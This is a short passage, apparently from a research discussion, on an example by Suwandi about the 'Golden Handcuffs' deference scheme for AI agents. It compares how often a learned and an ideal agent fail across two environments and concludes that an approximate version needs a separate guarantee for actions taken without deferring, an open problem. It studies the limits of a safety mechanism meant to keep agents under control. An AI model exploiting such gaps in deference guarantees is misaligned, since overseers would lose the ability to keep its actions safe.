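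In environment B, the learned agent never fails and the ideal agent always fails, so both fail half the time on average. The ideal agent's success in environment A depends entirely on how it breaks the tie. Suwandi therefore does not present the example as a counterexample to Golden Handcuffs under its own assumptions. But the example shows that an approximate version needs a separate guarantee for the actions it takes when it does not defer, and finding one is still an open problem.
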